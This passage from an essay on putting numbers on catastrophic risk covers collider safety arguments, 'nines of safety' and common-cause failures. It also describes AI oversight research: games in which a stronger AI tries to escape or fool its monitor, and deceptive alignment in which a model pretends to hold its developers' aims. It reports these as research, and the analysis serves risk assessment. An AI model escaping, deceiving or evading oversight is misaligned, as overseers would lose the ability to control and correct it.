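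Such scores are hard to convert into a risk because the effect of AI help depends on which stage it improves. In the model, all the stages must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If people already succeed at a planning stage half the time, perfect AI help there can at most double the total probability, whereas at a laboratory stage where they succeed one time in a thousand, it could increase the total up to a thousandfold. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, and few measure the practical stages that matter most.

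Anterola and colleagues were right to stop there. The Lewis group had likewise advised in 1978 that, where data are inadequate, analysts should use the trees to map how accidents could happen and state the limits of knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" the rest. A government can still use a map without numbers to decide which stage to guard and what to measure next.

### The Compton constant

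In May 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI, as physicists had calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere before the Trinity test. He called this probability the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The newspaper reported that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Elsewhere he has put the chance of losing control above 90%.

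The name is an awkward choice, since nobody has found a calculation behind Compton's figure. The figure has also changed between accounts. Pearl Buck gave three in a million (5.5 nines), The Guardian one in three million (6.5 nines), and Tegmark's own paper three in 100,000 (4.5 nines).

The Guardian did not print Tegmark's working, but a paper he wrote with three students shows the kind of calculation he had in mind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They had AI models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the players as chess federations do. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

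*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven. The researchers then plotted how skill in each game rose with a model's general ability, measured by its rating on a public site where people compare chatbots. They used the fitted lines to predict an overseer's chance of winning against an opponent 400 points ahead in *general* ability. They allowed for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check must succeed, so the chain is an AND gate and the probabilities of success multiply.

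| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer succeeds | Overseer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Code inspection | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| War game | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The war game comes closest to Tegmark's 90%, but it did not measure real escapes. Two AIs played the roles of an AI and its monitor, and a third made up the story and decided who had won. This narrator reused the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate in 12% of the games. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less reassuring than it looks.

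To apply these figures to superintelligence, we must also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested, that the links in the chain fail independently, and that companies use no other safeguards. Real superintelligence might be far more than 400 points ahead, which would make oversight even harder. The researchers acknowledge that their games are simplified and present them as a first step towards an estimate.

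The largest assumption is that the AI tries to escape, because the opponent in every game had instructions to win. The results therefore estimate the chance that oversight fails if an AI works against it. With a 90.6% failure rate, the chance of losing control would be 90.6% if a superintelligent AI were certain to work against oversight, and 18% if there were a 20% chance that it would. Most of the disagreement about p(doom) concerns how likely an AI is to work against oversight, and the games contain no evidence about that.

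Engels and colleagues also consider a risk that recurs. If each new round of supervision has the same chance *p* of permanent failure, and rounds come at intervals of *τ*, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

*t* = *τ* × log(½) ÷ log(1 − *p*).

With a 1% risk each month, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 50% after 69 months, or just under six years. With the same risk once a decade, it would take about 690 years. A government therefore needs to know how often a company takes the risk, as well as the risk for a single round.

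Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed, governments would find the political will to act. Companies could agree on the measurable part, since they can run the same tests. But even with identical test results, a company that assumed a 1% chance of an AI trying to escape would report a risk a hundred times lower than a company that assumed it was certain. Anyone comparing the two figures would need to see that assumption stated separately.

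## Allowing for errors in the safety argument

A risk figure normally does not allow for mistakes in the calculation behind it. Rasmussen's team may have left out a route to a meltdown, and the physicists at Los Alamos may have misunderstood nitrogen. Records of common accidents soon reveal a bad estimate, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. The chance that the experts have made a mistake may then be far larger than the risk they report.

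### The correction

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a way to allow for this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Experts who calculate a risk have really calculated *P*(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe *if* their argument is sound. A decision-maker needs *P*(*X*), the chance of catastrophe whether or not it is. The argument must be either sound or unsound, so the two cases add up:

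*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001,

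or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the chance that the argument had been flawed would be 99.9%.

Allowing for errors in the argument reduces the report's nine nines of safety to at most six. The reader has three nines of confidence in the argument and three nines of safety if the argument is wrong, and multiplying the two probabilities of failure means adding their nines.

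| Reported risk | Reported nines | Corrected risk | Corrected nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 in a million | 6.0 | 2 in a million | 5.7 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.0 | 1 in a million | 6.0 |
| 1 in a trillion | 12.0 | 1 in a million | 6.0 |
| Zero | infinite | 1 in a million | 6.0 |

Beyond about six nines, the experts gain nothing by refining their figure. They can raise the ceiling only by giving people more reason to trust the argument or to expect safety without it. The top row shows why engineers seldom need the correction for larger risks. The correction also matters little when the stakes are low, since an extra one in a million chance of a house fire wouldn't justify a second study.

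Adrian Kent had come close to the same idea in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), written during a dispute over an American particle collider. He argued that anyone who claims a risk is below some figure must be equally confident in every hypothesis behind the claim. That is slightly too strict, because a false hypothesis need not lead to disaster. The formula accounts for this through *P*(*X*|not *A*).

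### What a second argument adds

A second argument for safety can raise the ceiling considerably. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the ceiling rises from six nines to nine nines.

Most of that gain disappears if the arguments share an assumption. Suppose half of each argument's chance of failure comes from a theory that both rely on. There is then a 1 in 2,000 chance that the theory is wrong and both arguments fail. The chance that both fail through separate mistakes is only about one in four million, which is negligible by comparison. The ceiling is now 6.3 nines, so the second argument has added 0.3 nines instead of three. Similarly, a second pump in a reactor gives no protection against a flood that disables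 both pumps.

Shared assumptions can be hard to spot. Some physicists suggested informally that theory and astronomical observation might together show that a collider is safe, even if neither was enough alone. Kent pointed out that the two are not independent, because working out what the observations imply requires theory.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate *P*(*A*), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general science, such as Newton's laws. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for instance by deciding which planets matter to an asteroid's path. The calculations then produce the number. All three must be good enough for the purpose, so

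*P*(*A*) = *P*(theory) × *P*(model | theory) × *P*(calculations).

With invented failure rates of 0.1% for the theory, 0.5% for the model and 1% for the calculations, the argument as a whole would fail about 1.6% of the time.

Each part has failed in practice. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model ignored a reaction of lithium-7. The yield was 15 megatonnes instead of the expected four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

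For actual rates of error, Ord and colleagues turned mostly to medicine.

| Kind of error | Rate they used |
|---|---|
| A published paper bad enough for a journal to retract | 0.1% to 1% |
| A wrong dose when hospital staff give a drug | 1% to 2% |
| A wrong statistical result in *Nature* or the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |

The retraction rate is an adjusted figure. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and the higher range estimates the rate if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The raw rate has since risen about tenfold. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 6 retractions per 10,000 medical papers published from 1999 to 2022. But journals also retract papers for fraud. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions from 1982 to 2002 were for honest errors, whereas *Characteristics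 of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributes only 21.5% of 181 retractions to error and 63% to misconduct. Retractions for fraud in cancer research are weak evidence of how often careful physicists make mistakes. But journals retract a paper only when somebody notices a serious flaw, so the rate misses many errors.

Risk analysts have more time to check simple sums than people calculating drug doses do, so Ord and colleagues suggest one error per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk analysts. Even with a much lower chance of error, one in 10,000 at each step, a 30-step argument has a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

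A much larger survey gives the 11% figure some support. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found that 9.7% of the *p*-values in psychology papers did not match the data printed beside them. A *p*-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Only 1.4% of the *p*-values were grossly wrong, so most of these errors would not have changed the conclusion.

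The study that produced the 11% also tested whether the last digits of published numbers were evenly spread, but Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, showed that it had used the wrong statistical test. People had opened the article online more than 25,000 times by then, which illustrates how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, gathered more data and found that the digits were indeed uneven, but thought that journals' preference for striking results explained this better than miscalculation. The 11% does not depend on the test of digits, so the error does not affect it.

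These rates are only a rough guide to *P*(not *A*), because they measure different things. If any slip counts as making an argument unsound, *P*(not *A*) is high for a long report, but *P*(*X*|not *A*) is very low because most slips are harmless. If only a flaw that destroys the conclusion counts, *P*(not *A*) is lower and *P*(*X*|not *A*) is higher. Someone who takes *P*(not *A*) from a survey of misprints and *P*(*X*|not *A*) from imagining a total collapse of physics will greatly overstate the risk.

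### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the laboratory CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. The LHC would smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

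CERN's main reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had already caused similar collisions on Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that about 250,000 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision hit the Earth every second. That makes more than 3 × 10²² since the Earth formed. The LHC programme was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the collider's two largest detectors, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand such programmes.

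CERN's physicists acknowledged a gap in the argument. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision creates moves on at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so their products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close the gap for black holes with three layers of argument.

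1. Quantum theory implies that any black hole made at the LHC would decay almost instantly, in something like 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. If black holes did not decay, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and it is still here.
3. If they were stable and also lost their charge, the danger would depend on the distance below which gravity behaves as if space had extra dimensions. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. Above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

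The third layer covers every possible distance, and those between 1.5 and 20 nanometres twice. The first two layers also share an assumption, which here helps the argument. A black hole would lose its charge by a process very like the one that makes it decay, so if physicists are wrong about decay, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. Stable black holes would then stay charged, and the second layer would apply. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each layer reduces the doubt left by the last.

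It does not protect against mistakes that run through the whole paper. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) later repeated the analysis for a more powerful machine, with an improved method for estimating how many black holes the Earth would capture. Repeating the analysis can catch errors in the calculations, but it is less likely to catch an error in a theory that both papers use.

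The history of the LHC's safety case is probably a better guide to *P*(not *A*) than hospital records. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that in 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, but a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004, and CERN commissioned the work that led to the three layers. So one argument failed outright within two years and another lost much of its authority within one, which is a far worse record than one failure in a thousand. But neither setback gave anyone a positive reason to expect a disaster, which suggests that *P*(*X*|not *A*) is low.

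*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) pointed out another weakness in arguments from survival. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, even if most have not, because nobody is left on a destroyed planet to notice. White dwarfs are better evidence, since the loss of a distant star would not have killed the astronomers. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by basing a new estimate on the Earth's fairly late formation, which put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this estimate contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving a given period is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date is not evidence about the rate. If Kent is right, physicists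 relied on a flawed safety argument, and the estimate meant to repair it was also flawed.

The collider's years of operation since then are only mildly reassuring. Johnson notes that, on Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth even with just one extra dimension.

### Less than 10⁻⁴⁰

CERN's physicists published no probability of disaster. At a conference in Oxford in July 2008, however, Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, which would be more than 40 nines. According to Johnson's footnote, this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived until now if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. Mangano added that there are several such stars.

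This is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real, not the probability of the danger. By Bayes' theorem, someone who starts with a credence of one in a thousand that such black holes are possible would lower it to about 10⁻⁴³.

But the calculation assumes that the physicists have understood white dwarfs, cosmic rays and the capture of black holes. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that they have made a mistake that would let the star survive even in a dangerous universe. Its chance of surviving there is then about one in 10,000. The starting credence of one in a thousand falls only to one in ten million, which leaves seven nines instead of 43. More stars would not help much if the mistake applied to all of them. According to Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the argument ultimately relied on eight white dwarfs, and the evidence from all of them depends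 on the same physics.

Kent describes another way such numbers mislead. If a star would have met *N* fatal black holes on average, its chance of having met none is e⁻ᴺ. A survival chance of 10⁻⁴⁰ corresponds to an *N* of about 92. If black holes formed a hundred times less often, *N* would be 0.92 and the star's chance of surviving would be 40%. Such a small number may therefore rule out only a high rate of disaster and leave open a lower rate that would still be unacceptable.

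### What Ord and colleagues concluded

Ord and colleagues asked what a person would have to believe to accept the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*) to be below 1.5 in ten million, or 6.8 nines of safety. If only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. They described their numbers as illustrative and did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous.

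Others stated the paper's conclusion more strongly. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the journal version, *Probing the Improbable* (2010), says the paper found the risks to be "larger than the official estimates", although CERN had published no such estimate. Reason headlined its article on the Oxford conference *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, presenting the chance that the physics was flawed as the chance that the world would end. Ord asked for a correction and gave his own estimate of the chance of disaster, between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

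### Objections to the correction

Doubt about a safety argument should raise a very low risk estimate. If experts report a risk of one in a billion, correcting an error in their argument can lower the figure by at most one in a billion, but it can raise it by far more. For a reported risk of 50%, the extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues note that if experts report that disaster is almost certain, doubt about the argument should lower the figure.

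It is harder to answer the complaint that *P*(*X*|not *A*) is a guess, because the result depends heavily on that probability. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at one in 10,000.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Nines | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0 | 65,000 |
| 0.15% | 1 in 6.7 million | 6.8 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 10.0 | 0.65 |

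Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the number should be, and they treat this as a reason to do more work before going ahead. A physicist could reply that there are good grounds for a low number. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes. It could make them only if space has extra dimensions of the right kind, and there is no evidence for those. This reply is reasonable, but it is another argument for safety, with its own chance of being wrong. The physicist would have to show that it doesn't rest on the same theories as the rest of the case. The formula doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the dispute is about this number, which CERN's reports never discussed.

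Mangano objected at the conference that he could apply a one in a thousand chance of error "to everything". If so, no activity could ever be safe enough. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how dropping it could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also cite the point that nobody could run a lottery if people could not predict probabilities below one in a million. Lotteries are a special case, though, because organisers can check their odds against millions of tickets.

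The pencil example works for actions with no known route to disaster. The LHC had one, because physicists had proposed that it might make black holes. Many activities lie between these two cases. Sandberg, posting on his blog as Anders3 in October 2008, conceded that the set of barely possible risks is so large and vague that there is no longer a rational way to tell which ones to ignore. The correction therefore gives no rule for choosing what to investigate. Safety claims can still succeed, though, because independent arguments and checks can bring the total probability of disaster down to a level people accept. Ord and colleagues recommend having separate teams repeat the work and appointing one team to argue that the danger is real.

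### "Impossible", a tiny probability or a row of nines

Of these three ways to state a very small risk, "impossible" hides the chance of error most, because it gives the reader no figure to compare with that chance. The claim also gets stronger as people repeat it. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues restated this as "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then called their report "proof" of safety.

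Some of this was deliberate. Johnson cites a 2007 *New Yorker* article in which CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said that officials had instructions to call the probability zero instead of very small. Quantum theory gives a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table, and Engelen worried that the public would mistake a careless "not zero" about the LHC for a real threat. Johnson replies that the critics had a specific mechanism in mind, not a freak quantum event, and doubted the arguments that ruled it out. Still, the headline in *Reason* shows that Engelen had some cause to worry about how people would read a number.

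A tiny probability such as 10⁻⁴⁰ is more open to challenge, because a reader can at least ask whether anyone is that reliable. The same is true of forty nines of safety, which also make the ceiling easier to work out because nines add up. But a long row of nines makes each extra nine look like an equal improvement, when those beyond the ceiling add almost no safety. In *Nines of safety* (2021), Tao advised people not to demand an infinite number of nines, and they should be equally wary of claims to provide them.

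Using nines can also lead to a mistake when people combine conflicting opinions. Ord and colleagues applied their method to their own paper and supposed, very pessimistically, that it had a 90% chance of being wrong. The risk in their example would then be one in a billion with 90% probability and one in a million with 10% probability, which averages about one in ten million, or seven nines. Averaging the nines directly (nine-tenths of 9 plus one-tenth of 6) would give 8.7 and understate the risk by a factor of about 50. Analysts who report in nines should therefore average the probabilities and convert only the result. They can also report both figures, such as "nine nines if our argument is sound, six allowing for the chance that it is not".

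## Comparing options and combining safeguards

A government that has a risk figure will want to know which precautions would lower it most. To find out, its analysts have to multiply, add and subtract risks. Measuring safety in nines turns multiplication into addition, which is convenient for some of these calculations and misleading for others.

### Tao's rules

Suppose an activity has *n* nines of safety, and an independent precaution fails with probability 10⁻ᵐ. Harm occurs only if the danger arises and the precaution fails, which has probability 10⁻ⁿ × 10⁻ᵐ, or 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾, so the precaution adds *m* nines. Tao's *Nines of safety* applies this rule to COVID-19. Constant mask-wearing cut transmission about fivefold, which is 0.7 nines, and strict social distancing did about the same. With a vaccine that adds one nine, the three together add 2.4 nines, a 250-fold reduction.

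Under this rule, imperfect precautions still count. Seat belts only halve the death rate in car accidents, but this adds 0.3 nines of safety. One reader calculated that safety against dying from a COVID-19 infection falls by about one nine for every 20 years of age, from 3.3 nines at 40 to 2.3 at 60. Tao replied that a vaccine that cuts the risk of death tenfold therefore lowers this risk as much as being 20 years younger would. He advises asking of any precaution, "How many extra nines of safety does it add?"

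Repeating a risk reduces the number of nines of safety. If someone independently takes a risk with *n* nines of safety *k* times, the chance of avoiding catastrophe every time is (1 − 10⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. When the total risk is small, this is close to 1 − *k* × 10⁻ⁿ, so the risk is about *k* times as large and the number of nines falls by about log₁₀(*k*). A risk taken every year for a century therefore has about two fewer nines than the same risk taken for one year.

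| Nines for one year | Nines for a century, by the rule | Exact risk over a century | Exact nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 63% | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 99.997% | 0.0 |

The rule works well until the total risk approaches certainty. The number of nines cannot be negative, so Tao treats a negative result as a sign that failure is very likely.

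The same subtraction applies when more people face a risk. A person with a 2% chance of dying from an infection has 1.7 nines, but if ten members of a family catch it, the chance that at least one of them dies is 18%, which leaves the family with 0.7 nines. The subtraction doesn't apply to extinction. Extinction kills everyone at once, so one person's safety against it is the same as humanity's.

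Nines are awkward when a disaster has several possible causes, because their probabilities add. Two separate hazards with 2.0 nines each have 1.7 nines together. In Ord's estimates, unaligned AI has 1.0 nines and engineered pandemics have 1.5. Few readers could say offhand that the two together have 0.9. As percentages, the same risks are 10% and 3.3%, which add up to about 13%.

A precaution can create a risk of its own, as one of Tao's readers pointed out. Suppose a laboratory has 3.0 nines of safety and buys a system that should add two more. If the system itself causes the same disaster one time in 10,000, the laboratory ends up with 4.0 nines instead of 5.0, and making the system better at reducing the original risk will hardly help.

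### Safeguards that fail together

Tao's rule for precautions holds only if they fail independently. Two independent layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time should both fail 1% of the time, which is two nines. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, that shared cause occurs 1% of the time. Each layer also fails from separate causes 9% of the time, and these failures coincide 0.81% of the time. The joint risk is then 1.81%, or 1.7 nines.

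Engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor, *β*. According to Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, it is still the default way to model common causes in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. If each of two layers fails with probability *p*, both fail with probability of roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

| Each layer alone | Both, if independent | 5% of failures shared | 10% shared | 20% shared |
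|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 nines | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 nines | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 3.0 nines | 6.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Dependence between two layers reduces their combined safety by only a few tenths of a nine when the layers are poor, but by two nines or more when they are good. If each layer fails with probability *p* and a fraction *β* of those failures is shared, the joint risk can never fall below *βp*, so a second, identical layer adds at most log₁₀(1/*β*) nines. With a tenth of failures shared, the second layer adds at most one nine, even if each layer alone has five.

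Lagos and Ávila put typical beta factors at 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher where components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Field records suggest that engineers have been optimistic. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notices from six oil and gas installations and separated independent failures from shared ones. They recommended beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. For emergency shutdown valves, they raised the figure from 5% to 12%.

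The records varied widely. Some installations had no shared failures for certain equipment while others had far too many, and the 20% for fire dampers comes from only 44 dangerous failures. Still, the correction is modest on a logarithmic scale. Raising the share of failures with a shared cause from 5% to 12% lowers the safety of a pair of valves by at most 0.4 nines. Ignoring shared causes altogether would be a much larger error.

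The beta factor is the hardest number to find when assessing a catastrophe. Engineers usually have plenty of data on single failures but very little on joint ones, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes. Even a good figure for pairs does not determine how many components will fail together in a larger group. Lagos and Ávila compared several models of a 30-component system in which a fifth of each component's failures also disabled any given other component. The average number that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.2 to 6.0 across the models.

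The same problem arises for AI developers who rely on many imperfect safeguards at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, or ten nines of safety. If they always fail together, the developer has one nine. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, the developer has two nines, eight fewer than if the techniques were independent.

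Dung and Mai then judged which of seven conditions would make each of seven real techniques fail. Three of the cheapest train a model on feedback from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor, and these share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learns early on to pretend to have the aims its developers want. Two other techniques complement each other better. One has AIs debate in front of a human judge, and the other changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. But both could fail if the model behaves differently in situations unlike its training.

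These judgements are exploratory, as Dung and Mai say, and not always consistent. Their table lists one technique, in which people split hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, as having no weakness to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They give no probability for any of the seven conditions, so nobody can calculate a beta factor from the list. The list does give developers a reason not to add up nines for the three feedback methods.

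Their practical advice is that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances. For example, suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A developer could add one that fails only 5% of the time, but with four-fifths of those failures happening when the existing safeguard has also failed. Both would then fail together 4% of the time, or 1.4 nines. With an independent safeguard that fails 20% of the time, both would fail together only 2% of the time, or 1.7 nines. Tao's question should therefore be narrowed to how many nines the precaution adds in the cases where everything else has already failed.

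The rule for repeated exposure can also overstate the risk when outcomes are dependent. Tao imagines a workforce in which trained workers never fail at a task and untrained workers always fail. If nine in ten workers are trained, a manager who picks one at random has one nine of safety. Having the same worker do the task a hundred times still leaves one nine, because the only uncertainty was about whom the manager picked.

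The Trinity test was like this. Nitrogen would have behaved the same way in every such test, so nearly all the risk lay in the first. A thousand tests would still have had about Compton's 5.5 nines, rather than the 2.5 that the rule gives. Anyone who spreads Ord's 10% for unaligned AI evenly over the century, at 3.0 nines a year, assumes that the danger is more like an annual lottery than a fixed fact people have yet to discover. Ord's figure alone cannot support that assumption.

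### Percentage points against nines

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Each addresses a different disaster that would kill a million people, and each disaster has a single chance to happen.

| Programme | Nines added | Percentage points removed | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts a risk from 20% to 10% | 0.3 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Cuts a risk from 1% to 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9,000 |

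The government should choose the first programme, assuming it wants to save as many lives as it can on average, because that programme is eleven times as good as the second when judged by expected loss. A comparison in nines would instead rank the second programme as more than three times as good.

One of Tao's readers asked him how nines could be reconciled with putting a monetary value on death. Tao answered that nines compare costs in relative terms, and agreed that in absolute terms a step from 98% to 99% survival saves no more lives than one from 50% to 51%. The absolute comparison is the one that matters for a minister deciding how to spend money.

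Nines are useful here because they describe a safeguard the same way wherever it is installed. A filter that stops nine-tenths of a hazard adds one nine at any site, if it works independently of the other defences. It removes 18 percentage points from a 20% risk but 0.9 points from a 1% risk. A catalogue could sensibly list safeguards by their nines, and a buyer could then calculate the percentage-point reduction for a particular site.

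Nines of safety also make it easier to compare harms of very different sizes. The base-10 logarithm of the expected loss is the logarithm of the harm minus the number of nines. If death counts as a loss of $1 million, or 10^6 dollars, an action with six nines of safety against death has an expected cost of $1. Tao suggested this method to a reader who wanted to weigh a small chance of dying against a larger chance of catching a cold.

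Some safety engineers combine probability and severity incorrectly. A reader described a common method that scores each failure from 1 to 5 for probability and for severity, then multiplies the two scores. The original military standard tied the probability scores to specific ranges, most of them about ten times apart, but many later manuals omit the ranges. If every step on both scales means a tenfold increase, the scores are logarithms and engineers should add them. A failure that scores 3 for both then has the same expected loss as one that scores 1 for probability and 5 for severity, since each pair adds up to 6. Multiplying gives 9 and 5, which makes the rare catastrophe look much less important than it is.

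### One chance or a continuing hazard

The comparison changes if the danger returns every year. With a constant yearly risk *p*, the average time until the disaster is 1/*p* years, so each extra nine multiplies it by ten. Cutting a yearly risk from 20% to 10% raises the average from 5 years to 10, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 100 years to 1,000. Ranking the two programmes by nines therefore gives the right order here, which ranking them by percentage points would reverse.

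This seems to reverse the Effective Altruism Forum commenter's argument that probabilities suit repeated events but not existential risk. Percentage points measure what a precaution is worth when there is a single chance of disaster, and logarithms are most useful when the hazard is repeated.

The commenter has a good reply, though, because a risk can repeat in two ways. A surgeon who operates on a thousand patients faces a thousand separate chances of a death, and one patient's death doesn't affect the others. The proportion who die is what matters, as the commenter said, and each percentage point represents ten lives. Extinction can happen only once, but humanity may be exposed to the risk every year and must survive each year to reach the next. On this view, the commenter chose a suitable scale for the wrong reason. Nines suit extinction because the exposure repeats, and the event's uniqueness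 matters only because it ends the series.

That is the strongest argument for nines, but it holds only if the reduction in risk is permanent. If humanity faces a 1% risk every year and a precaution lowers it to 0.1% for one year only, the average time to disaster rises from 100 years to 100.9. If this year's risk is 20% and every later year's is 1%, halving this year's risk raises the average from 81 years to 91. In both examples, each percentage point removed from this year's risk adds one year, so percentage points are again the right measure. Cancelling a single dangerous experiment reduces risk only temporarily, while a lasting ban on such experiments might justify counting in nines.

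The reduction must also apply to the total risk. If AI and all other hazards each contribute a 1% yearly risk, the average time to disaster is about 50 years. Making AI ten times safer raises that to about 91 years, not 500, because the other hazards remain. A campaign that adds a nine of safety against AI therefore adds a nine to humanity's safety only if AI accounts for nearly all of the danger.

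### Averaging experts

Advisers often disagree, and a decision-maker may want to combine their figures into one, but the average depends on whether the figures are probabilities or nines. Suppose one adviser puts a risk at 10%, another puts it at 0.001%, and there is no reason to trust either more. The average of the probabilities is about 5%. The same estimates in nines are 1.0 and 5.0, which average 3.0, or a risk of 0.1%, about a fiftieth of the first result.

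If one expert has the correct model of the danger and nobody knows which, 5% is the right figure for calculating expected loss, because an even chance that the risk is 10% contributes five percentage points by itself. Averaging nines lets a single very confident adviser outweigh everyone else. Including even one of the superforecasters who put the risk of extinction at exactly zero would make the group's combined estimate zero.

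Many forecasters average log odds instead. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes this as a popular way to combine one expert's 10% with another's 1%, but recommends the ordinary average. The table compares the methods, and its last row uses the medians of the concerned and sceptical groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

| Two estimates | Average of probabilities | Average of nines | Average of log odds |
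|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
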